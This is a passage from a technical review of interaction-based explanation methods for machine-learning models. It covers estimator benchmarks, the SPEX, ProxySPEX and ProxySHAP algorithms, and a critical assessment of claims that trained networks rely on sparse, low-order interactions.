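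Kim and Lee also report that TT-FSI is faster than SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ while giving exact answers. But the extra speed matters only if the model's outputs are already available or the model is very fast. At a tenth of a second per run, getting all 16,384 outputs for 14 features takes 27 minutes, so saving a few seconds of arithmetic makes little difference. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features, which means 33 million masked inputs. Within that limit, exact scores are useful for checking the accuracy of estimators.

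### Which estimator works best?

Muschalik and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose into *shapiq*, with 100 games that each combine an application, a dataset and a model. Varying the settings gives 2,042 configurations with precomputed true scores. Some games explain predictions, while others divide credit among training examples (data valuation) or among the models in an ensemble. For games with up to 16 players, they stored the output for every possible set of players, at most 65,536 per game. Larger games are limited to trees and artificial functions, whose true scores can be calculated in other ways.

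They compared the estimators on Shapley values and on interactions up to order 3, using the squared error and the share of the five largest scores that each estimator identified. No method won everywhere:

| Task | Best estimators |
| --- | --- |
| Explaining one prediction | regression, including KernelSHAP-IQ |
| Explaining a model's uncertainty | regression |
| Feature importance without labels | regression |
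| Valuing training examples or datasets | stratification, including SVARM-IQ |
| Choosing members of an ensemble | stratification |

SHAP-IQ and random orderings were usually in the middle. Muschalik and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the games. A model trained on more examples usually performs better whichever examples they are, so the size of a set is a good predictor of its value, and stratification uses this. Size is less informative about a prediction, which can jump when one particular word appears.

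Regression also lost accuracy when large interactions dominated, as they did in data valuation. This fits an earlier result for SHAP-IQ, which estimated Faith-Shap less accurately than regression on film reviews but more accurately on an artificial function with 30 features and 50 interactions of random sizes. Most of those interactions involved far more than two features, so they acted as noise in a regression on pairs.

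Regression is therefore a sensible first choice for explaining a single prediction, unless the model is a tree ensemble or a suitable graph network, for which exact scores are available. The benchmark is little help for neural networks with hundreds of features, because their true scores are unknown.

### How many scores can a reader use?

Even if scores could be computed instantly and exactly, someone would still have to read them. A model with 20 features has 210 scores for single features and pairs, and 1,350 when triples are included. Muschalik and colleagues warn that plots with many interactions can cause information overload and lead people to misinterpret a model. They suggest that wider use may require testing explanations with people, and leave open how many scores a reader can handle.

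The usual solution is to show only the largest scores, but this makes estimation errors more important. Suppose that all 1,140 triples have true scores of zero and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimate at the top of the list will then be about 0.1 in size purely by chance. Margins of error like those from SHAP-IQ can help detect such cases, provided they account for the number of scores compared.

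Tsai and colleagues shortened the list the most, showing only one pair of words per film review. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" had a score of +0.82, although each word alone had a negative score. In a negative review, the pair "only" and "good" had a score of −0.38, although each word alone had a positive score. One pair is easy to understand, but it may account for only part of the prediction. To measure how much a short list leaves out, one can use only the listed scores to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs not used for estimation, and report the R².

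## How can interactions be found among hundreds of inputs?

The estimators in the previous section score every group of features up to the maximum order, but a 1,000-word document has about 8 trillion groups of up to five words. Several methods published since 2025 instead search for the few groups with large interactions and treat the rest as zero. This works only if large interactions are rare. Qin and colleagues found some evidence of this in language models, where the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs.

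### The Boolean Fourier transform

The first of these methods searches for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a set S compares masked inputs that keep an even number of the features in S with those that keep an odd number:

F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(T), summed over all sets T.

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of features in S that the masked input keeps. The same signs turn the coefficients back into outputs:

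v(T) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(S), summed over all sets S.

For the pair in "not bad", the inputs with both words or neither get a plus sign, and the inputs with only one get a minus sign. The coefficient is therefore (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.

| Set | Output v | Möbius coefficient a | Fourier coefficient F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| bad | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| not, bad | +1 | +4 | +1 |

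Multiplying F(S) by (−2)ˢ, where s is the size of S, gives the Banzhaf interaction index. The index is +4 for the pair and +1 for "not", the average of the word's two effects, −1 and +3. Similar formulas give the other indices, so one can choose an index after the search.

The sign patterns of any two different sets are orthogonal, like the parts of functional ANOVA for independent features. The average squared output therefore equals the sum of the squared coefficients, and both are 1.5 for "not bad". Dropping a small coefficient adds only its square to the average squared error.

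Orthogonality also keeps noise from concentrating in a few coefficients. Suppose there are ten features and each output has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each Fourier coefficient averages 1,024 outputs, so its error is about 0.003. A Möbius coefficient of order s adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs without averaging them, so its error is 0.2 for a pair and 3.2 for the set of all ten features. A search for the largest Möbius coefficients would mostly find noise in large groups. According to *SPEX*, an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise.

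The disadvantage is that one simple interaction can require many Fourier coefficients. If the output is 1 when five particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, the function has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/32.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

Justin Singh Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues released *SPEX* in February 2025. The method chooses masked inputs so that sums of coefficients can be computed from the model's outputs, then identifies which coefficient dominates each sum.

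A small example with three features and two switches shows how the sums arise. The first switch controls feature 1, the second controls feature 2, and both control feature 3. A masked input keeps the features that have an odd number of their switches on:

| Switches on | Features kept |
| --- | --- |
| none | none |
| first | 1 and 3 |
| second | 2 and 3 |
| both | 1 and 2 |

Applying the Fourier formula to these four outputs, with switches in place of features, gives four sums instead of eight separate coefficients:

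- F(∅) + F(1, 2, 3)
- F(1) + F(2, 3)
- F(2) + F(1, 3)
- F(3) + F(1, 2)

SPEX normally uses eight switches and connects them to features at random, which gives 256 masked inputs and 256 sums. With 1,000 features, each sum contains a vast number of coefficients. But if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

To identify that coefficient, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with some features flipped, masking those it kept before and keeping those it masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features. Suppose the second sum in the example is 1 and comes from a single coefficient. That coefficient is F(2, 3) if flipping feature 2 changes the sum to −1, and F(1) if the sum stays at 1.

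Flipping one feature at a time would identify any set but would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead flips groups of features, which it takes from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. These codes add check digits to a message so that the receiver can repair a limited number of errors. Here the message is a list of 1,000 digits, with a 1 for each feature in the unknown set and a 0 for every other feature. The sign changes supply the check digits. The decoder starts with a list of zeros and treats each missing 1 as an error to repair.

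A code that corrects five errors can therefore identify a set of up to five features. This takes about 5 × log₂(1,000), or 50, repetitions. This number is close to the minimum, because distinguishing 8 trillion possible sets requires at least 43 yes-or-no answers.

The smaller coefficients in a sum can produce wrong signs, which count towards the same limit of five errors, so the decoder can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five. SPEX also tries reversing the least certain signs, which sometimes recovers a set beyond this limit.

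Two large coefficients may still fall into the same sum, so SPEX runs the procedure three times, each with its own random arrangement of switches. With 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum in a given arrangement, and a 97% chance of being so in at least one of the three. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the sums in all three arrangements. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the process until it finds no new coefficients. This is a form of message passing, an algorithm in which connected parts of a problem exchange estimates.

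The approximate number of model runs for 1,000 features is

3 arrangements × 256 masked inputs × 5 errors × about 10 = about 38,000.

The exact number in the experiments was 43,008. The message and its check digits don't fit in a code of 1,023 digits, so the experiments used the next size up, which requires 55 repetitions plus one set of runs without flipping.

### Tests on long texts

The researchers tested SPEX on two models. With DistilBERT, the features were words in 160 film reviews. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, the features were words in 100 passages from DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, and sentences in 100 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

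Faithfulness here is the R² between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs on 10,000 random masked inputs. The table compares SPEX with the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, which both give one score per feature, and with Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order that could be computed.

| Text | Features | SPEX | One score per feature | Faith-Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
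| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | too slow |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

*SPEX* reports an improvement of up to 20% over one score per feature for large inputs. For inputs with at least 64 features, the gain in R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the text and its length. SHAP did much worse than the methods in the table, and its R² was usually negative for long reviews. This comparison is unfair to SHAP because the test masks about half the features at random, while the regression behind Shapley values gives most weight to inputs with very few or very many features masked.

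The explanations also became less complete as reviews grew longer. SPEX found an average of 370 nonzero coefficients for reviews of 8 to 15 words, but only 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. Most words in the longest reviews therefore had no coefficient of their own, and the explanations left 29% of the variance unexplained.

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The researchers took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of their sentences that were labelled. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of model runs they tried. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction contained exactly the three labelled sentences.

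That example is more convincing than the overall score. A single labelled sentence receives the full score, so a method can score well without combining the right sentences. The labels also mark what a person needs to answer the question, but a language model may have learned some of the facts in training.

### An altered trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. The SPEX paper uses a version in which the trolley is moving away from the people and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. The model has to say whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The right answer is clearly "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

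To explain the mistake, they used the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" as the value function. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are central to the original problem, so the researchers suggested that the model had overfitted to it.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test in which replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" barely changed the answers, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is useful evidence because the edited prompts are ordinary English, unlike masked inputs. But it doesn't establish a four-way interaction, since changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked just as well. Testing for one would require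 replacing the words in different combinations.

Llama 3.2 3B answered only 11.8% of trials correctly, but for different reasons. SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet" in the sentence about muscle strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives another reason not to pull the lever.

### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

To reduce the number of model runs, ProxySPEX (Butler et al., May 2025) fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. Boosted trees are a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

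The Fourier coefficients of a tree come from combining its branches, starting at the leaves. Where a tree splits on a feature, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients without that feature, and half their difference gives those with it. Take a tree that reproduces "not bad" and splits first on "not":

| Coefficient | Branch with "not" masked | Branch with "not" kept |
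| --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | −1 | 0 |
| bad | +1 | −1 |

Halving the sums gives −0.5 for ∅ and 0 for "bad", and halving the differences gives −0.5 for "not" and +1 for the pair. These are the four coefficients found earlier. ProxySPEX adds up each coefficient across all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. ProxySPEX can then refit the coefficients it kept to the model's outputs.

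Boosted trees need fewer model runs because they learn large interactions from smaller ones. A tree first splits on the feature that reduces the error most, then splits each branch on features that matter within it. This works if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that the subsets of an important set are usually important too. To check this, Butler's team took the sets with the largest coefficients in explanations of film reviews and image captions, and removed one feature from each set in turn. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

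This figure partly reflects how hierarchy was measured. A single feature passes the check whenever the empty set is on the list, and the empty set is likely to be there because its coefficient is the model's average output. Fourier coefficients also tend to produce hierarchy. For example, if the output is 1 only when three words are all present, all eight subsets of the triple have Fourier coefficients of the same size. Still, the evidence suggests that trees suit these models. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, and its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear model with one score per feature.

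Fitting the trees takes time, which limited the overall speedup over SPEX to about three times for DistilBERT and five times for the larger CLIP model. The speedup should be greater for models that are slower to run.

Trees have trouble finding an interaction when smaller subsets of its features have no effect of their own. In three-way XOR, no single split reduces the error, so the tree has no basis for choosing the first feature. Tests confirmed the problem on artificial functions made of ten five-feature interactions and no lower-order coefficients. SPEX does not depend on lower-order effects, so it may be the better choice when interactions like these are likely.

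The same approach can find interactions among training examples or parts of a model. Butler's team treated the 50,000 training images of an image classifier as features, using the results of 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained on random halves of the data. They found groups of near-duplicate images with redundant effects, and images from different classes that together helped define a boundary. They also looked for interactions among 96 attention heads at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. When they used the results to choose which heads to remove, the pruned model answered history questions more accurately than when they used a linear model to choose.

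### ProxySHAP: correcting the trees' errors

The interactions that ProxySPEX finds belong to the trees, and the trees may differ from the model. ProxySHAP, introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* in May 2026, can correct for this difference. For any linear interaction index,

score for the model = score for the trees + score for the trees' errors.

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly. Each leaf of a tree applies only when the input keeps certain features and masks others. For example, the leaf for "bad" without "not" has the value −2. Written with 1 for a kept word and 0 for a masked one, it contributes

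−2 × bad × (1 − not) = −2 × bad + 2 × not × bad.

The leaf therefore adds −2 to the Möbius coefficient of "bad" and +2 to the pair's coefficient. The leaves for "not" alone and for both words each add +1 to the pair's coefficient, giving the correct total of +4. Similar formulas give Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly.

This avoids first computing Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4ᵈ for a tree of depth d. In tests, extraction was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times faster. Fourier extraction was slightly faster only for some three-way interactions in shallow trees.

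To estimate the second part, ProxySHAP subtracts the trees' predictions from the model's outputs and applies the SHAP-IQ estimator to the differences. If the trees fit well, the differences and the sampling noise are both small. The corrected scores would be exact if every masked input were included.

With a limited number of runs, however, the correction can add more error from noise than it removes from bias. For Shapley interactions of order k among n features, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With 100 features, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs but 10,000 for triples. The researchers recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In their tests, it improved pair scores for up to 90 features when there were enough runs, but made triple scores worse beyond about 30 features. Leaving out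 the correction and accepting the trees' bias is therefore usually better for inputs with hundreds of features.

ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX across a benchmark of 54 datasets, with squared error often orders of magnitude lower. Both methods used the same kind of trees with the same settings, so the trees do not explain the difference. ProxySPEX discarded the smallest Fourier coefficients, keeping enough of the largest to make up 95% of the sum of squares. Raising this cutoff brought ProxySPEX's scores closer to ProxySHAP's, but they took much longer to compute.

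They also explained how CLIP matched 200 images with their captions, using about 60 to 72 features per example. ProxySHAP without correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and took about a tenth of the time. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the results.

The evidence that ProxySHAP works is weaker for long texts. The language tests used only short film reviews. The three largest datasets were tables with 1,024 to 1,776 features, but the models being explained were boosted trees, which gives a tree surrogate an advantage. Accuracy on those tables therefore does not show how well ProxySHAP would work on a 1,000-word document.

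### What can go wrong

All these methods depend on the model having structure they can find. With 1,000 large coefficients instead of 100, only about 2% would be alone in a given SPEX sum, and SPEX would identify few of them. Adding a switch doubles the number of sums, but also doubles the number of model runs. A low R² on new masked inputs can reveal such a failure, but not which interactions are missing.

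Explaining generated text also requires a single number to represent the whole answer. SPEX measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer when parts of the input are masked. This value can fall if masking changes the answer's wording but not its meaning. In the experiments, the model was asked for very short answers, which reduced this problem. Longer answers could instead be scored by how similar they are in meaning to the original, but the interactions may then depend on how similarity is measured.

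The masked inputs are also unnatural. SPEX and ProxySPEX mask about half the features at random, so a 1,000-word review becomes roughly 500 words scattered among placeholder tokens. Testing on more masked inputs does not solve this problem, because an explanation could predict the effects of placeholders very well and still be wrong about ordinary edits. Tests with synonyms, like the one for the trolley problem, are therefore valuable too.

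Finally, the runs explain only one prediction. At one second each, the 43,008 runs for a 1,000-word input would take about 12 hours in sequence, and a tenth as many would take over an hour. SPEX chooses all its masked inputs in advance, so it can process them in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

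## Do trained networks rely on a few low-order interactions?

SPEX and its successors work only when a model has few large interactions. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the much broader claim that most kinds of trained networks reach their outputs through a small number of interactions. The group calls these interactions symbolic concepts and had published more than 30 papers on them by 2024.

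The claim combines three properties. Interactions are sparse if only a few coefficients are large. They are low-order if the large coefficients belong to small groups of features. They are transferable if the same groups matter for other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task, which makes them more likely to be meaningful. One property doesn't imply another. For example, a product of 20 features is sparse but not low-order, and a function with a large coefficient for each of the 190 pairs of those features is low-order but hardly sparse. The strongest evidence is for sparsity in inputs with about ten features.

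### AND and OR interactions

The group calls a Möbius coefficient an AND interaction, because it adds to the output only when every feature in the set is present. An OR interaction adds to the output when at least one is present:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T contains every feature except those in T.

OR interactions can shorten an explanation. If a network recognises the sky from any one of ten blue patches, one OR interaction describes this, whereas describing the same function with Möbius coefficients takes 1,023 nonzero ones.

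To use both kinds, the group splits each output into two parts, and computes AND interactions from one part and OR interactions from the other. It chooses the split that makes the total size of all the interactions as small as possible. Each set then has two coefficients but only one output, so the best split may not be unique. For "not bad", with outputs of −1, −2 and +1, three possible explanations are:

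| Interaction | AND only | Mixed, first version | Mixed, second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| "bad" | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| either word (OR) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| both words (AND) | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| total size | 7 | 5 | 5 |

All three versions reproduce every output. The two mixed versions tie for the smallest total, but "not" has no effect of its own in one and a positive effect in the other.

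### Counting interactions and testing transfer

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that 10 to 100 AND interactions were enough to approximate the outputs of most of their networks. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) tested more networks, trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. They divided a motorbike, for example, into parts such as the seat and the front wheel. They called an interaction salient if it was more than 5% as large as the largest one for the same input, and found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input.

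Li and Zhang also raised the main objection to their own programme, which is that coefficients that can reproduce any function might have no meaning for the network. They argued that meaningful interactions should reappear elsewhere, and tested this in three ways:

- For inputs of the same class, they listed the interactions that were most often salient. A list of 30 to 100 usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an input.
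- They compared networks trained for the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, with the strongest the most likely to be shared. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5%.
- They checked whether an interaction pushed the output in the same direction for different inputs. It usually did so more than 80% of the time.

Transfer was weaker for networks trained with random labels on some examples or with noise added to the inputs. This is the best answer to the objection, because the coefficients of those networks add up to the output just as exactly.

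However, the comparison with random sets exaggerates the agreement between networks. Most random subsets of ten features contain four to six features. If salient interactions are mainly single features and pairs, they come mostly from only 55 candidates. Two networks that each picked 30 of these at random would agree on about 55% of their choices. A fairer test would compare the salient interactions with random sets of the same sizes.

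Agreement between networks also looks weaker when the measure includes the sizes of the interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their initial weights. For each pair, they added up the smaller of the two sizes for every interaction and divided by the sum of the larger sizes, so identical networks would score 1. Normally trained pairs scored 0.25 to 0.40, and pairs trained to resist adversarial inputs scored 0.45 to 0.63.

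*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) proposes extracting the interactions that several networks share. This may give more stable explanations, but the explanations then agree across networks partly because the method selects for shared interactions.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, gave three conditions under which they prove a limit on the number of salient AND interactions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of m features. The conditions are:

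1. No interaction involves more than M features. This holds if all derivatives of the network above order M are zero.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m increases, so the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
3. Confidence does not collapse under masking. For some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

The proof starts from sums of coefficients. Let A_k be the sum of all coefficients of order k. A group of k features lies inside a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the sets of size m, so

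ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] A_k, summed over k from 1 to M.

The second and third conditions keep ū(m) between 0 and mᵖ ū(1), so the averages grow no faster than a power of n. The proof then uses the equations above to bound each A_k by a term of order n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the coefficients.

The last step turns a sum into a count. Let η_k be A_k divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same coefficients. It is close to zero if positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. The number of interactions of order k with a size of at least τ is then no more than

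|A_k|/(τ|η_k|).

If p + δ is small and there is little cancellation, this limit is far below the number of possible sets. But calculating η_k requires the interactions themselves, so the theorem can't show in advance that a network is sparse.

Ren, Gao and colleagues compared the limit with actual counts in three language models, using up to 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. They treated ten meaningful words in each sentence as features and left the other words in place, which gave 1,024 possible sets per sentence. They found that p was about 0.9 to 1.5 and that 85% to 90% of sentences met the second condition.

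| Model | Salient interactions, condition 2 met | Salient interactions, condition 2 not met | Average theoretical limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The first condition is the hardest to accept because, when M is small, it assumes part of what the group wants to show, which is that the network is low-order. With ten features and M = 3, at most 175 coefficients can be nonzero, which is already below all three limits in the table. In the experiments M was 9, so the condition excluded only the set of all ten words, and the result depended almost entirely on the other conditions. The group defends the condition by arguing that an interaction among 100 features would usually be an overfitted pattern, since masking any one of them would switch it off. They also measured high-order interactions in the three models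 and found them close to zero, but only after applying the AND-OR split and a correction for noise.

The other two conditions exclude some very simple functions. In "not bad", the average output with only one word present is −1.5, which is below the baseline output of 0 and so violates the second condition. The product x₁x₂ has a single AND interaction, but neither feature has an effect alone, so ū(1) is zero and the third condition fails for every p. The conditions are therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary for sparsity. Ren, Gao and colleagues say they aimed to identify common conditions for sparsity, and they do not claim that every network is sparse.

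They also list exceptions, including periodic functions, random noise, large OR relations and parity (whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even). A small network they trained on the parity of ten digits had a p of about 10 to 20. They consider parity untypical of classification, and suggest treating a large OR relation as a single concept and removing it before counting the rest.

### Sparsity depends on how one counts

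The number of terms a function needs depends on the kind of term. The table shows the number of terms, excluding the constant, for three functions of ten features. Parity here is +1 for an odd number of features and −1 for an even number.

| Function | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all ten present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| at least one present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
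| parity | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

Each function is as simple as possible in one column and as complicated as possible in the other two. A short list of AND interactions therefore shows that the network's outputs are well suited to being described with AND interactions. A network that needs a long list of them may need only a short list if its outputs are described in other terms.

Several steps in the group's method also favour short lists of interactions. The AND-OR split minimises the total size of the interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues adjusted the baseline values to make explanations sparser, but kept each within a tenth of a standard deviation of the feature's average. When counting interactions in the language models, Ren, Gao and colleagues used only AND interactions, but allowed each output to shift by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full input and the baseline.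 They treated these shifts as noise and chose them to make the interactions smaller. An interaction among five words combines 32 outputs, so the shifts could change it by up to 128% of that difference.

These adjustments are legitimate if the goal is a short approximate description, because the adjusted outputs stay close to the real ones, but they make the counts weaker evidence about the network itself. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to random functions with similar average outputs.

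The threshold also matters, because a relative threshold can make even the parity function look partly sparse. The size of its AND coefficients doubles with each feature added to the interaction, so only 386 of the 1,023 interactions reach 5% of the largest.

Percentages are especially misleading for longer inputs. In the language models, roughly 3% to 5% of all possible interactions were above the threshold, which is 30 to 50 for ten words. The same percentages would give about 31,000 to 52,000 for 20 words. The claim holds for long inputs only if the count grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, which experiments with ten features cannot establish. The experiments also miss some interactions among many words because they leave the other words in place. If one of the ten words interacts with twenty unmasked words, the effect appears as a main effect of that word.

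### How interactions change during training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports that networks pass through two phases during training. Before training, medium-order interactions dominate. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions shrink, leaving mainly low-order ones. In the second phase, the network gradually learns higher orders again, and the gap between test and training loss starts to grow at about the same time. The researchers interpret the second phase as a move towards overfitting.

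*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in image, text and point-cloud networks, including AlexNet and small versions of BERT. For images, the features were ten randomly selected patches.

Randomness is enough to explain the starting pattern. If all the outputs were independent random numbers, a coefficient of order k would have a typical size proportional to 2^(k/2), and there would be C(10, k) of them, so their total size would be greatest at order 6. The first phase therefore looks like the removal of random structure left by the initial weights.

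To explain the second phase, Ren, Zhang and colleagues describe training as a regression on the interactions of the finished network. They assume that noise disturbs each interaction, and that the noise's variance doubles with each feature added to the interaction and fades as training continues. This noise penalizes interactions among many features, so the best fit uses mainly low-order interactions while the noise is strong, and higher-order ones return as it fades.

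The resulting curves matched the measured ones well, but they are not independent predictions, because the calculation starts from the interactions of the finished network and the researchers chose the noise level at each stage to give the closest match. The proof also assumes that the noise in different interactions is independent, although interactions that share features are calculated from many of the same outputs.

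If the two-phase pattern is general, the number of low-order interactions depends partly on when training stops. A network trained for longer may rely on larger groups of features even if its design and task stay the same.

### Are middle orders hard to learn?

Another result from the group seems to contradict the claim that networks prefer low-order interactions. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) reports that networks learn very simple and very complex interactions but few in between. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same U-shaped pattern in image, text, tabular and point-cloud networks.

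The contradiction arises because the researchers use "order" differently, to mean the number of other features present when a pair's interaction is measured. For each context size m, they average the pair's discrete derivative over all contexts with exactly m features, then average the absolute values over pairs and inputs. The results were large when m was below about 10% or above about 90% of the number of features, and small near the middle. A pair can have a large value at high m even if it isn't part of a large group of interacting features. For example, the product x₁x₂ has a discrete derivative of 1 in every context, so its strength is the same at every m.

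Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of possible contexts. With n features, a pair has C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m. They assume that the training signals from these contexts average zero, and prove that the learning strength is then proportional to

(n − m − 1)/√C(n − 2, m).

The signals in the middle are weak because so many different ones nearly cancel.

The U-shape is hard to interpret because the same averaging affects the measurement. With 12 features, each pair has one context of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5. If the outputs were random numbers, averaging over 252 contexts would shrink the typical result by a factor of about 16, so the same U-shape would appear without any learning. The researchers also used a smaller effective number of features in the formula to bring its curve closer to the data.

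Their training experiments are more informative. When they added terms to the loss that encouraged or discouraged chosen context sizes, the networks' preference changed. Networks steered towards small contexts generalised better and were more robust to adversarial inputs, while those steered towards large contexts fitted the training data better.

### Fine-tuned language models

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example answers. They fine-tuned five Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of emotions, legal questions and general instructions. At each stage, they sorted AND and OR interactions by whether fine-tuning had removed, preserved or added them.

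Fine-tuning removed interactions mostly within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mainly high-order, and almost none appeared with the same sign in a language model of a different design. The preserved interactions were mainly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their total strength came from interactions that the other model shared. Later training added many high-order interactions that the other model mostly lacked, while the gap between training and test loss grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise for a short time and then overfits, and that tracking interactions could show when to stop.

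The comparison with another model is the strongest part of this evidence, though, like the earlier transfer tests, it needs an allowance for group size. The other measures are weaker. The researchers treat interactions as noise-like when their positive and negative effects cancel, as those of the removed interactions almost completely did, but essential interactions can also mostly cancel. The AND interactions in "not bad" are −1, −2 and +4, so only 1/7 of their total size remains after cancellation, even though they are essential to the answer.

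They also predicted the next token from each type of interaction alone, and the preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones. This partly repeats the cancellation result, because interactions that add up to zero give log-odds of zero, and therefore a probability of 50%, whatever the correct token is. High-order coefficients are also sensitive to tiny changes in the outputs, so some of the removed and new interactions may reflect measurement noise. For deciding when to stop training, the loss on held-out data already shows overfitting and takes much less computation.

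### Evidence from outside the group

The theory of spectral bias, which describes the parts of a function a network learns first, gives a separate reason to expect low-order interactions. In the limit of very wide, fully connected networks, training behaves like regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. If each feature is −1 or +1, that similarity depends only on the number of features on which two inputs agree. The network then learns each Fourier coefficient at a rate that depends only on the coefficient's order.

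These rates add up to a fixed total across all sets. With 20 features there are 184,756 sets of order 10, so each can have at most 1/184,756 of the total. The rate also never increases from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next. Such networks therefore learn the low-order parts of the target first unless the high-order parts are much stronger.

This supports the low-order part of the claim, but only for Fourier coefficients and simplified networks. It doesn't imply sparsity, because a network could use every small group of features. It also describes a function over all inputs, while the group's coefficients describe masked versions of a single input.

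Results from SPEX and ProxySPEX provide some evidence that feature interactions in language models are sparse, but SPEX searched only for small groups of features, so its results do not rule out interactions among large groups.

### Does predicting masked outputs reveal the computation?

Ren, Li and colleagues argue that an explanation encodes the same logic as the network if it reproduces the network's output on every masked input. Ren, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that surrogate models in general can match a network's outputs without sharing its inference patterns, but they believe interactions are an exception because they are sparse and transferable.

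A small example shows why matching outputs is not enough. For inputs of 0 and 1, these two networks both compute x₁x₂:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

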